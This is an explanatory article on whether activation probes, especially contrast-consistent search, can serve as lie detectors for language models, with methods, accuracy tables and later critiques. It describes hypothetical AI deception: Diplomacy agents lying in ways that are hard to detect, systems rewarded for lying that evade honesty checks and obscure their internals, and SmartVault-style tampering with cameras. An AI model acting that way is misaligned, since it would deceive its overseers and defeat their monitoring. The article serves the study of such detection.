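# Claims from 2022–2023 that activation probes could serve as AI lie detectors

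## What an activation probe is, and what would make it a lie detector

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal numbers to estimate whether the text the network is processing has a given property. Between December 2022 and December 2023, several research groups built probes to detect truth and reported that the probes could tell true statements from false ones using only the internals of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Some also said that such a probe could show when a model lies, which is a much stronger claim and needs a different kind of evidence.

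### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) traces the prompt "New Orleans is in" through a model. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" comes to carry information about "New" and "Orleans", and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce a longer text, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

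The vectors that the model's layers compute are called activations, or hidden states. In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries. Nobody assigned meanings to these entries, since pre-training only adjusts the model to predict text better. But anyone who can run the model on their own machine can record the activations, and whatever the model has computed about a sentence by the middle layers must be encoded in them.

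### How a probe reads them

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) tests probes on image classifiers and compares them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Each probe measures whether information about some factor is present at its point, without changing the model.

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier gets. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector *h* by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

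p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a truth probe, *p* is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The probe receives only *h*, not the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using only a brain scan to tell whether a person believes a claim they are thinking about.

In a toy case, activations have only two entries, so each statement is a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is at (2, 1) and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is at (1, 3), and the probe has weights (2, −1) and constant −1. The true sentence gets the sum 2×2 − 1 − 1 = 2, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.88. The false one gets 2×1 − 3 − 1 = −2, which becomes about 0.12. The weights define an arrow on the sheet, two steps right for every step down, and a point's score rises as it moves along that arrow. If true statements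 in general lie further along the arrow than false ones, the arrow is a truth direction. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

Researchers usually fit a probe's weights to labelled examples. They run a few hundred or a few thousand statements through the model, record the activations, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the weights until the probe's probabilities match the labels "true" and "false". The claims began with contrast-consistent search, a December 2022 method that finds a direction without labels. With either approach, researchers then test the probe on statements not used to fit it.

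### Truthful, honest, lying

The terms for what such a probe might detect come largely from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a governance paper on what standards society should set for AI systems that make statements. It distinguishes two properties that people conflate in everyday speech. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. The paper also calls a system undeluded if all its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, so a false statement means that the system was dishonest, held a false belief, or both.

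A model that outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has failed to be truthful, but the sentence alone doesn't show why. The model may be honest but mistaken, with internal states that represent Sydney as the capital and an output that matches them. It may instead be copying a misconception, because training taught it to continue text the way people write it. If people often name Sydney, that is the most likely continuation, even where the activations mark Canberra as correct. Or the model may represent Canberra as the capital and assert Sydney anyway, because a prompt told it to mislead the user or because training rewarded the wrong answer. Only this last case is a lie in the sense the probe studies need, which is an assertion that contradicts what the model internally represents as true.

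Whether a copied misconception counts as a lie depends on the definition. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which describes an approach to reading and changing concepts as directions in activation space, divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty. It counts an answer as dishonest whenever it departs from the model's internal concept of truth, which makes the copied error a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses instead on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. It distinguishes this from both being wrong and saying a known falsehood without deceptive intent. A detector that does well under one of these definitions could therefore do badly under the other.

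All of this assumes that a model has beliefs, which some researchers deny. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, a system like GPT-3 had. They suggested that a good way of ascribing beliefs would predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and would correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. Because of this difficulty, they defined an AI "lie" without referring to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little pressure towards truth. They also preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard, because an inspector can check a statement against the world without examining the model's internals. A rule that required only honesty would leave a loophole, since a system with an incentive to state a falsehood could comply by coming to believe it.

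### Why people wanted a detector in 2022

Developers first train language models to imitate human text, then often train them to produce answers that human raters approve of. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced contrast-consistent search, pointed out that either step can lead a model to output false statements. A model trained to imitate people repeats their errors, and a model trained for approval is rewarded for any errors the raters miss, which will be more common as the questions get harder. Burns and colleagues attributed the problem to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, so they doubted that larger models alone would fix it.

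Evans and colleagues compared the position human raters will eventually be in to that of a hunter-gatherer asked to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. One possible solution they mentioned was to build more transparent systems, in which something like a lie detector test could measure truthfulness or honesty. The usual approach is to ask the model, as EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes, but this fails in the cases that matter, where training has made the model's answers unreliable.

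The project page takes its name from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. Latent knowledge is information a model holds internally, whether or not its output states it. The report illustrates the problem of eliciting it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans look good because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, and the problem is to get that information out.

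The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand, so the training set consists of easy cases. Two very different reporters would fit it perfectly. The designers want the direct translator, which translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree on every easy case but give different answers when the tampering is too clever for a person to spot. If the people who label the training set make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

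ARC set a severe test for solutions. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, a "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail, and one plausible counterexample is enough to reject the strategy, even if the situation is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method suited to human-level systems could stop working soon afterwards, with too little warning to replace it. ARC's announcement presented the report as part of a plan for solving alignment in the worst case. Burns and colleagues treated the same problem as an empirical question on which current models already allowed progress. A probe can be an advance by their standard and still fail ARC's test, which is one reason readers formed different impressions of the early results.

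### Four claims

To get from a probe that scores well on a list of facts to a working lie detector, one has to establish four claims:

1. A direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones.
2. That direction tracks what the model itself takes to be true.
3. Comparing the probe's reading with the model's output catches lies.
4. The comparison still works when the model has a reason to hide what it takes to be true.

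High accuracy on new statements is the right kind of evidence for claim 1, but it needs a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the debate about linguistic uses of the method, Belinkov (2021) explains that an accuracy of 87.8 would not mean much by itself. Probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on randomised labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tend to do well on this test. But the test suits properties of single words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

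No accuracy figure of this sort establishes claim 2, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. Sorting them by "accepted by the scientific community", "believed by most Westerners" or "easy to verify online" would give almost the same result. A probe that tracks one of these properties is a smaller version of the human simulator. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found some evidence of this problem in probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained earlier that year on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". None of the statements contained a "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would give,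 so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but rival properties that nobody has thought of are harder to remove. Claim 2 therefore needs out-of-distribution tests, which use a different kind of material from the training data, and especially tests on cases where the model is wrong. If a model represents "Sydney is Australia's capital" as true, a probe that tracks the model's representation should score that sentence as true, even though the usual measure would count this as an error. A probe that scored it as false would be reading something other than the model's representation of what is true.

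A probe may also find information that the model does not use. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a certain property could not help with the task, yet probes still recovered that property from the activations. Zou and colleagues therefore treat a successful reading as only a correlation. Before anyone draws a causal conclusion, they ask for tests that stimulate or suppress the activity to see whether behaviour changes, or remove it to see whether performance drops. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly make accuracy only one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with coherence across negations and rephrasings, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output.

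For claim 3, a researcher needs known lies, which are harder to obtain than known falsehoods. The researcher has to establish that the model takes Canberra to be Australia's capital while it outputs Sydney. Telling the model to lie may not establish this. Smith and colleagues argue that the model may treat the instruction as a request to play a part, and they show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what the model takes to be true. If the prompt does change this, the output is honest, so a probe that reports no lie is correct and the researcher's label is wrong.

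Probes are also less useful for monitoring when lies are rare. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of both lies and honest answers, and a model lies in 10 answers out of 1,000. The probe catches 9 of the lies but also flags 99 honest answers, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. A probe with high accuracy on a balanced list of facts can therefore be close to useless for monitoring. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, since *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

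Claim 4 matters most for safety, but Burns and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had not evaluated their method on active lying because they knew of no existing set-up for doing so. Such a set-up has to give the model a reason to lie. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice produces falsehoods on cue, but Smith and colleagues think it is probably executing a trained response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A detector that works on these trained responses may miss lies that are meant to deceive. Training could also work against the detector. Evans and colleagues foresaw that a system that earned more reward by lying freely would have an incentive to get around honesty checks, and that this could make its internals harder to read. The tests that now exist are not encouraging. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs,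 verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and found that activation probes that gave a useful signal on prompted lies did sharply worse on these models.

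## Finding a truth direction without labels: contrast-consistent search

Training a truth probe usually requires someone to label each training statement as true or false, so the training data can't go beyond what people already know. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in December 2022 to avoid this. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. Burns and colleagues searched for a direction in activation space with this property, which they expected few features other than truth to have inside a language model. The search uses neither labels nor the model's own answers.

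### Contrast pairs and mean normalisation

The researcher starts with questions that each have two mutually exclusive answers, which need not be "yes" and "no". For a film review, the question might be whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. The researcher writes the question out twice, once followed by "positive" and once by "negative", to form a contrast pair. Both texts are then run through the model, and the activations are recorded at the last token, by default in the last layer.

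The two texts differ in their final word and in whether they are correct. Only correctness is of interest, but a probe can easily pick up the final word instead. A probe that merely detected whether a text ended in "Yes" would give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. Its answers would never contradict each other, but they would be useless for telling which text is correct.

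To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation. They then do the same for the "No" texts, using the "No" average. This step is called mean normalisation. The table below shows its effect on two questions from the paper, using invented activations with only two entries each. The first entry depends on the final word and the second on whether the answer is right.

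| Text | Activation | Average for its group | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 2) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first entry is now zero everywhere, so a probe can no longer use the final word. The second entry is 1 for both correct answers and −1 for both incorrect ones. Real activations won't separate this neatly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the step as removing the most salient difference within the pairs, and notes that CCS implicitly assumes the next most salient difference is knowledge. Burns and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that CCS needs this mean normalisation to work at all, but that rescaling the activations matters less.

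### The two losses

CCS then fits an ordinary linear probe to the normalised activations. For each question, the probe produces two probabilities: p⁺, that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, that the "No" text is true. Since there are no labels to match, the optimisation procedure instead adjusts the weights to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

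confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Suppose p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The "Yes" text gives a 0.9 chance that the answer is yes, and the "No" text gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The consistency loss is the square of the difference between these estimates, 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, 0.2² = 0.04. CCS averages the two estimates to get a single prediction, 0.85. Any value above 0.5 counts as "Yes", provided that high values mean "true".

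| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The second and third rows show why CCS needs both losses. With only the consistency loss, a probe could output 0.5 for every text without penalty, and with only the confidence loss, it could output 0 for every text. The total loss is low only when the probe puts one answer near 1 and the other near 0.

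The procedure averages the total over all the pairs. Because the result can depend on the random starting weights, Burns and colleagues run it ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels. A low loss shows that a direction treats opposite answers as opposites, but not that it tracks truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency structure.

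### Which side means "true"

The last row of the table swaps the two probabilities in the first row. The losses are identical, but the prediction drops from 0.85 to 0.15, so "Yes" becomes "No". In the toy example, weights of (0, 4) give correct answers a probability of about 0.98 and incorrect ones about 0.02, and weights of (0, −4) reverse these values at the same loss. CCS sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. This is a serious problem for a lie detector, because choosing the wrong group would make it label honest answers as lies and lies as honest.

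Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy on each test set twice, taking each end of the direction as "true" in turn, and reported the higher figure. This uses the correct answers to make one binary choice, so the reported accuracies are not entirely unsupervised, even though the search for the direction is. It also means that CCS can't score below 50% on any test set.

An appendix to the paper proposes a way to identify which group is true without labels. Suppose that CCS puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different groups. One of them must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The false group is the one where CCS puts the "and" sentence.

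Burns and colleagues described this test but didn't use it in their evaluations. Burns later worried in an online comment that the open models of the time might handle such compound sentences too poorly for a linear probe to read them accurately. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, did use conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. But *CCS on compound sentences*, which covers about 500 evaluations, gives some support to Burns's worry. In Meta's Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to stay accurate on compound ones, though its successor, Llama 3 70B, showed some transfer. The software package in *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) instead deals with the ambiguity by adding Platt scaling, a standard way to rescale and shift a classifier's scores that ordinarily uses some labelled examples.

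### How accurate the probes were

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models of three types. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. GPT-J has only a decoder, like the models behind ChatGPT. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and are built to fill in missing words. To get answers from these two, the researchers first fine-tuned them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

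The questions came from ten existing datasets. Two ask whether a review is positive or negative, two ask for the topic of a text, and two ask whether a statement follows from a passage or whether a passage answers a question. The other four cover the more plausible cause or effect, the better ending to a story, yes-no reading questions and everyday physical reasoning. So "true" usually meant "the correct label for this text", and few of the examples resembled statements a person might lie about. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or all 500 from the smallest, with the two answers equally common. They fitted the probe on 60% of the examples and tested it on the other 40%. They also wrote each question in 8 to 13 wordings, about nine on average, because phrasing can strongly affect a model's accuracy.

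"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two alternatives. The first, the "zero-shot" method, compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so the paper shifted the threshold until each answer was chosen half the time. This calibration raised accuracy by about 5 points, which makes the calibrated method a fairer baseline than the raw output. The second was logistic regression, a linear probe fitted with the correct labels. The paper treated it as a ceiling, since CCS looks for the same kind of direction without those labels.

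| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) | CCS minus zero-shot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −12.9 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | +4.0 |

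The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, which inflates its zero-shot score. The exclusion seems reasonable, but CCS also scored below zero-shot on RoBERTa, where this explanation doesn't apply.

The paper's main result is the four-point average advantage, which is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions the researchers sampled, since they estimate a standard error of no more than about 0.8 points. But the standard error doesn't account for the choice of models. T5 contributes most of the advantage, and the average gain across the other four models is just under 2 points. CCS also closes only about a quarter of the accuracy gap between asking the model and using a supervised probe. On GPT-J, the closest of the six to a present-day chatbot, CCS reached 61.7%, where random guessing would give 50%.

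However, CCS's accuracy varied less across different wordings of the same task than that of calibrated zero-shot prompting, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1. Beating the model's own answers was never the main aim, and the more surprising result in 2022 was that a search without labels could find a direction this accurate.

### Evidence that the direction is more than a quirk of one dataset

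An accuracy of 71.2% could come from something particular to each dataset, such as which of two labels tends to be correct. To check this, Burns and colleagues fitted a probe on each dataset and tested it on every other one, including those with different answer words. In most cases the transferred probe did about as well as one fitted on the test task itself. A probe fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% when transferred, slightly above the average without transfer. This is good evidence for claim 1, that a direction separates true from false, because a direction found on one task also works on quite different ones.

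Contrast-consistent search doesn't give a ready-made detector for single statements. In the transfer tests, the researchers normalised the activations separately for each dataset, so they needed a batch of contrast pairs from the new task before they could score any. Someone monitoring a chatbot one answer at a time would need another source for a suitable average to normalise the activations.

The researchers also found that CCS often worked with few examples, and sometimes with a single contrast pair, although results then varied a lot between datasets. They tried two simpler methods that drop the consistency and confidence losses. Both subtract one normalised activation in each pair from the other and then split the differences into two groups. One splits them along the direction in which they vary most, and the other along a direction in which they form two tight clusters. These methods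 averaged 70.1% and 70.2% accuracy, about a point below CCS. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a prominent feature in these models and therefore easy to find. The comparison also suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and the normalisation, and that the two losses add a little.

Another worry was that CCS might be detecting the answer the model was about to give, in which case it would always agree with the output and could never expose a lie. The best evidence against this comes from a version of DeBERTa without the extra fine-tuning. The researchers put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the text of an Amazon review, so that the model's output at the final token should have carried little information about the answer. CCS classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method based on those outputs.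 The test covers one model and one easy dataset, but it shows that a probe can recover information largely missing from the output at the same point.

### The misleading-prefix test

The paper came closest to studying lying in a test where the researchers tried to make the models answer incorrectly. Language models tend to continue text in the same style, so a prompt full of wrong answers might lead to more wrong answers, even if the model's activations still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Before each question, the researchers placed seven short questions with absurd answers. According to these answers, life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon.

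When UnifiedQA was prompted to give incorrect answers, its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like what a lie detector would need. Burns and colleagues called it an initial proof of concept, and their abstract reports that CCS maintains high accuracy "even when models are prompted to generate incorrect answers".

UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models that the prefix misled to any great extent:

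| Model | Zero-shot, no prefix (%) | Zero-shot, with prefix (%) | CCS, no prefix (%) | CCS, with prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

RoBERTa's and GPT-J's answers were slightly more accurate with the prefix. On DeBERTa and T0, CCS lost slightly more accuracy than the zero-shot answers did. The evidence for the claim of robustness therefore comes from one model.

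Even for that model, the result depends on where the probe reads activations. The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from the decoder, the part that produces the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the answers themselves. The researchers took this as a sign that activations further from the output are more robust and that CCS can make use of them. That is plausible, but it also means that a probe in the wrong place loses accuracy along with the output. In a model like GPT-J, which has no separate encoder, an investigator would have to find a suitable layer some other way.

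The researchers report in a footnote that the models behaved in much the same way when the prefix contained correct answers instead of wrong ones. The drop may therefore have occurred because the prompt was unlike UnifiedQA's training data, not because the model was imitating false answers. To check for imitation, the researchers looked at UnifiedQA's most likely next tokens on film reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, those words became less likely and irrelevant tokens became more likely, many of them numbers like those in the prefix. Burns and colleagues considered this some evidence of imitation. But a model that responds to a film review with a number seems confused, and there is little reason to call its answer a lie.

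These averages also don't establish claim 3, that comparing the probe with the output catches lies, because that comparison has to work for individual answers. If the probe and the output made their errors independently, the UnifiedQA figures with the prefix would imply that they disagree on about 36% of the questions. In roughly a third of those disagreements, the output would be right and the probe wrong. The actual share of these false alarms depends on how much the errors overlap. Even when the probe is right, a disagreement here would show at most that the model gave a wrong answer it had the information to correct, since the prefix gave UnifiedQA no reason to deceive anyone.

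### Diplomacy agents and the untested case

Burns and colleagues do discuss models that would have a reason to lie. In the related work section, they imagine agents trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding success) to play Diplomacy, a game in which players have incentives to lie to each other. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect while still internally representing that they are lying. Questioning them would be unreliable because their answers would be deliberately misleading. But techniques like CCS "may still be able to detect" the lies, since an investigator could look for an internal representation of the truth that conflicts with the agents' messages.

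This thought experiment describes a lie detector and covers claim 4, that the comparison still works when the model has a reason to hide what it takes to be true. To carry it out, an investigator might write a contrast pair about whether an agent will attack a certain ally next turn, run both versions through the agent, and compare the probe's reading with what the agent promised. None of the paper's experiments resembles this. Its models had no opponent and nothing to gain from a false answer, and the questions were about texts and everyday situations, not about a model's own plans.

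Burns and colleagues are more careful in the limitations section, where they say they did not evaluate CCS on active lying or deception. They suggest that a future set-up involving such behavior would be a good stress test. CCS might need changes to pass it, they add, such as a better guarantee that the probe tracks whether a text is true and not just what the model outputs. The decoder results had already shown the possibility of a probe following the output in one model, and that possibility remained open for active deception, the case that matters most.

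They also say that, even without deception, CCS can only work if a direction in the activations separates true inputs from false ones. This requires the model to be able to judge whether an input is true, and to actually do so while processing it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when these conditions hold. In the Diplomacy case, an agent might keep track of its real plans while it writes to an ally, yet not compare those plans with a test sentence that an investigator gives it afterwards. CCS would then have no such direction to find, even though the agent had lied.

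The paper's conclusion returns to the more hopeful view. If human evaluators would disapprove of a model's bad behaviour, the model may learn to lie about it to earn more reward, but unsupervised methods "may still work even in this scenario" because they don't rely on those evaluators. In a companion post about the paper's place in a wider plan for alignment, Burns extends the argument to models that know more than people. The paper's description of its results became slightly more cautious over time. The first version says the work "suggests" that an external source of ground truth may not be necessary, while a later revision calls it "a proof of concept" for that idea. In online comments on follow-up work, Burns described CCS as "more of a prototype than something ready for practice" and doubted that the models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense.

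## Tests of whether contrast-consistent search finds what a model knows

The accuracy figures for CCS don't show what the probe detects, because the right answer to an easy question is also the one that most people, or a well-informed character in the prompt, would give. To separate these possibilities, some researchers added distracting features to the text or trained models to answer wrongly when the context contained a marker. Others re-examined the original experiments to see what conclusions they could support.

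### Many probes, perhaps one split

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. A single probe fitted on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes fitted on each, so CCS was not finding a different feature for each task. This result strengthens claim 1, that a direction separates true from false.

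Roger also measured the accuracy of probes with random, untrained weights, which the original paper had not done. These averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. They can score above 50% because the evaluation swaps a probe's answers whenever its accuracy is below 50%. Random probes are therefore a better baseline than 50%, though CCS still beat them. One of CCS's creators replied that the margin was not small, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors.

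Roger then ran CCS 20 times in a row, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the runs. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

The 20 probes could all be picking up the same split between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose that activations have two entries, with every correct answer at (1, 1) and every incorrect one at (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first entry is perfect, and so is one that reads only the second, although their directions are at right angles. Almost any random weights also work once we fix the sign. But if we remove the direction that runs from the average incorrect answer to the average correct one, every point lands on (0, 0) and no probe works. Roger found the same in real activations, where removing that one direction brought both CCS and supervised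 probes down to about 50% accuracy.

Roger concluded that it might be hard to tell which of the many directions corresponds to the model's beliefs. The CCS author who replied was more optimistic, since 20 probes that sort statements the same way are equivalent for practical purposes. Testing whether the probes give different answers on unfamiliar questions would settle this, but Roger's experiments didn't measure that.

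His results on the loss are harder to reconcile with the theory behind CCS. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text gets a loss of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. On test questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this because they often gave inconsistent probabilities, classifying the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question as both true or both false. Their accuracy stayed high because they were usually more confident about the version they classified correctly.

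Finally, Roger added a few words after the answer. A trailing "That's right!" shouldn't matter much if CCS detects whether a statement is true. It made no difference on UnifiedQA, but on GPT-J's last layer it sharply reduced CCS's accuracy without hurting supervised probes. CCS was more accurate on activations from eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a model like GPT-J mostly keeps information used to predict the next token.

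### What the contrast pairs contribute

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss, because the two simpler methods in the original paper did almost as well without that loss.

The simpler of the two is principal component analysis (PCA), which splits the differences within pairs along the direction in which they vary most. Let X be the "Yes" text's score along some direction and Y the "No" text's score. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of the difference is

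Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains, the first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair that scores 1 and −1 has a squared difference of 4, while a pair that scores 1 and 1 has a squared difference of 0. PCA therefore rewards much the same things as CCS, but it rewards them in any feature that differs strongly within pairs, whatever the feature means.

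Later experiments supported Emmons. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google found that the two methods' answers agreed more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracy would. Fry, Fallows and colleagues, in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss and, in one setting, got probes with very similar weights. These results weaken the argument that the probe must be detecting knowledge because it satisfies the logical constraints that knowledge would, though they don't make CCS less accurate.

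### An irrelevant feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this doubt by proving that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no feature of a question, however irrelevant. Suppose the feature has the value *h*, either 1 or 0, and the probe gives the "Yes" text the probability *h* and the "No" text the probability 1 − *h*. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, which is also 0, since one of them must be 0. The averaged prediction is *h* itself.

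For example, let *h* be 1 if the question contains a digit:

| Question | Right answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | CCS loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 2+2=4? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 2+2=5? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This probe has zero loss but gets only half the questions right, which is no better than guessing. A perfect truth probe would also have zero loss, so you can't distinguish the two by their loss.

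A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Suppose a probe gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for a question. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The sum of the two probabilities is still 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss does change, because it rewards only outputs near 0, but Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats 0 and 1 alike. With that version, flipping the answers to any set of questions leaves the total loss unchanged.

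Farquhar and colleagues note that their proof shows only that such probes exist as mathematical functions, not that a linear probe could compute them from real activations or that training would find them. The digit probe has to give opposite outputs for the "Yes" and "No" texts, and swap them depending on the question. A linear probe can do that only if the model represents this combination of features along some direction, which has to be tested experimentally.

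### Banana, shed and Alice

The experiments used three of the original datasets and three models: Chinchilla (a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model), T5, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS and the other unsupervised methods in judging the reviews fell to 50%. PCA had learned to tell which word was present. CCS results were mixed, but many of the 50 probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Supervised probes still worked, and plots of the activations showed a second, fainter grouping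 by sentiment, so the information about the reviews was still there. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected, and on Chinchilla's topic questions the right answer was often more prominent than the added word.

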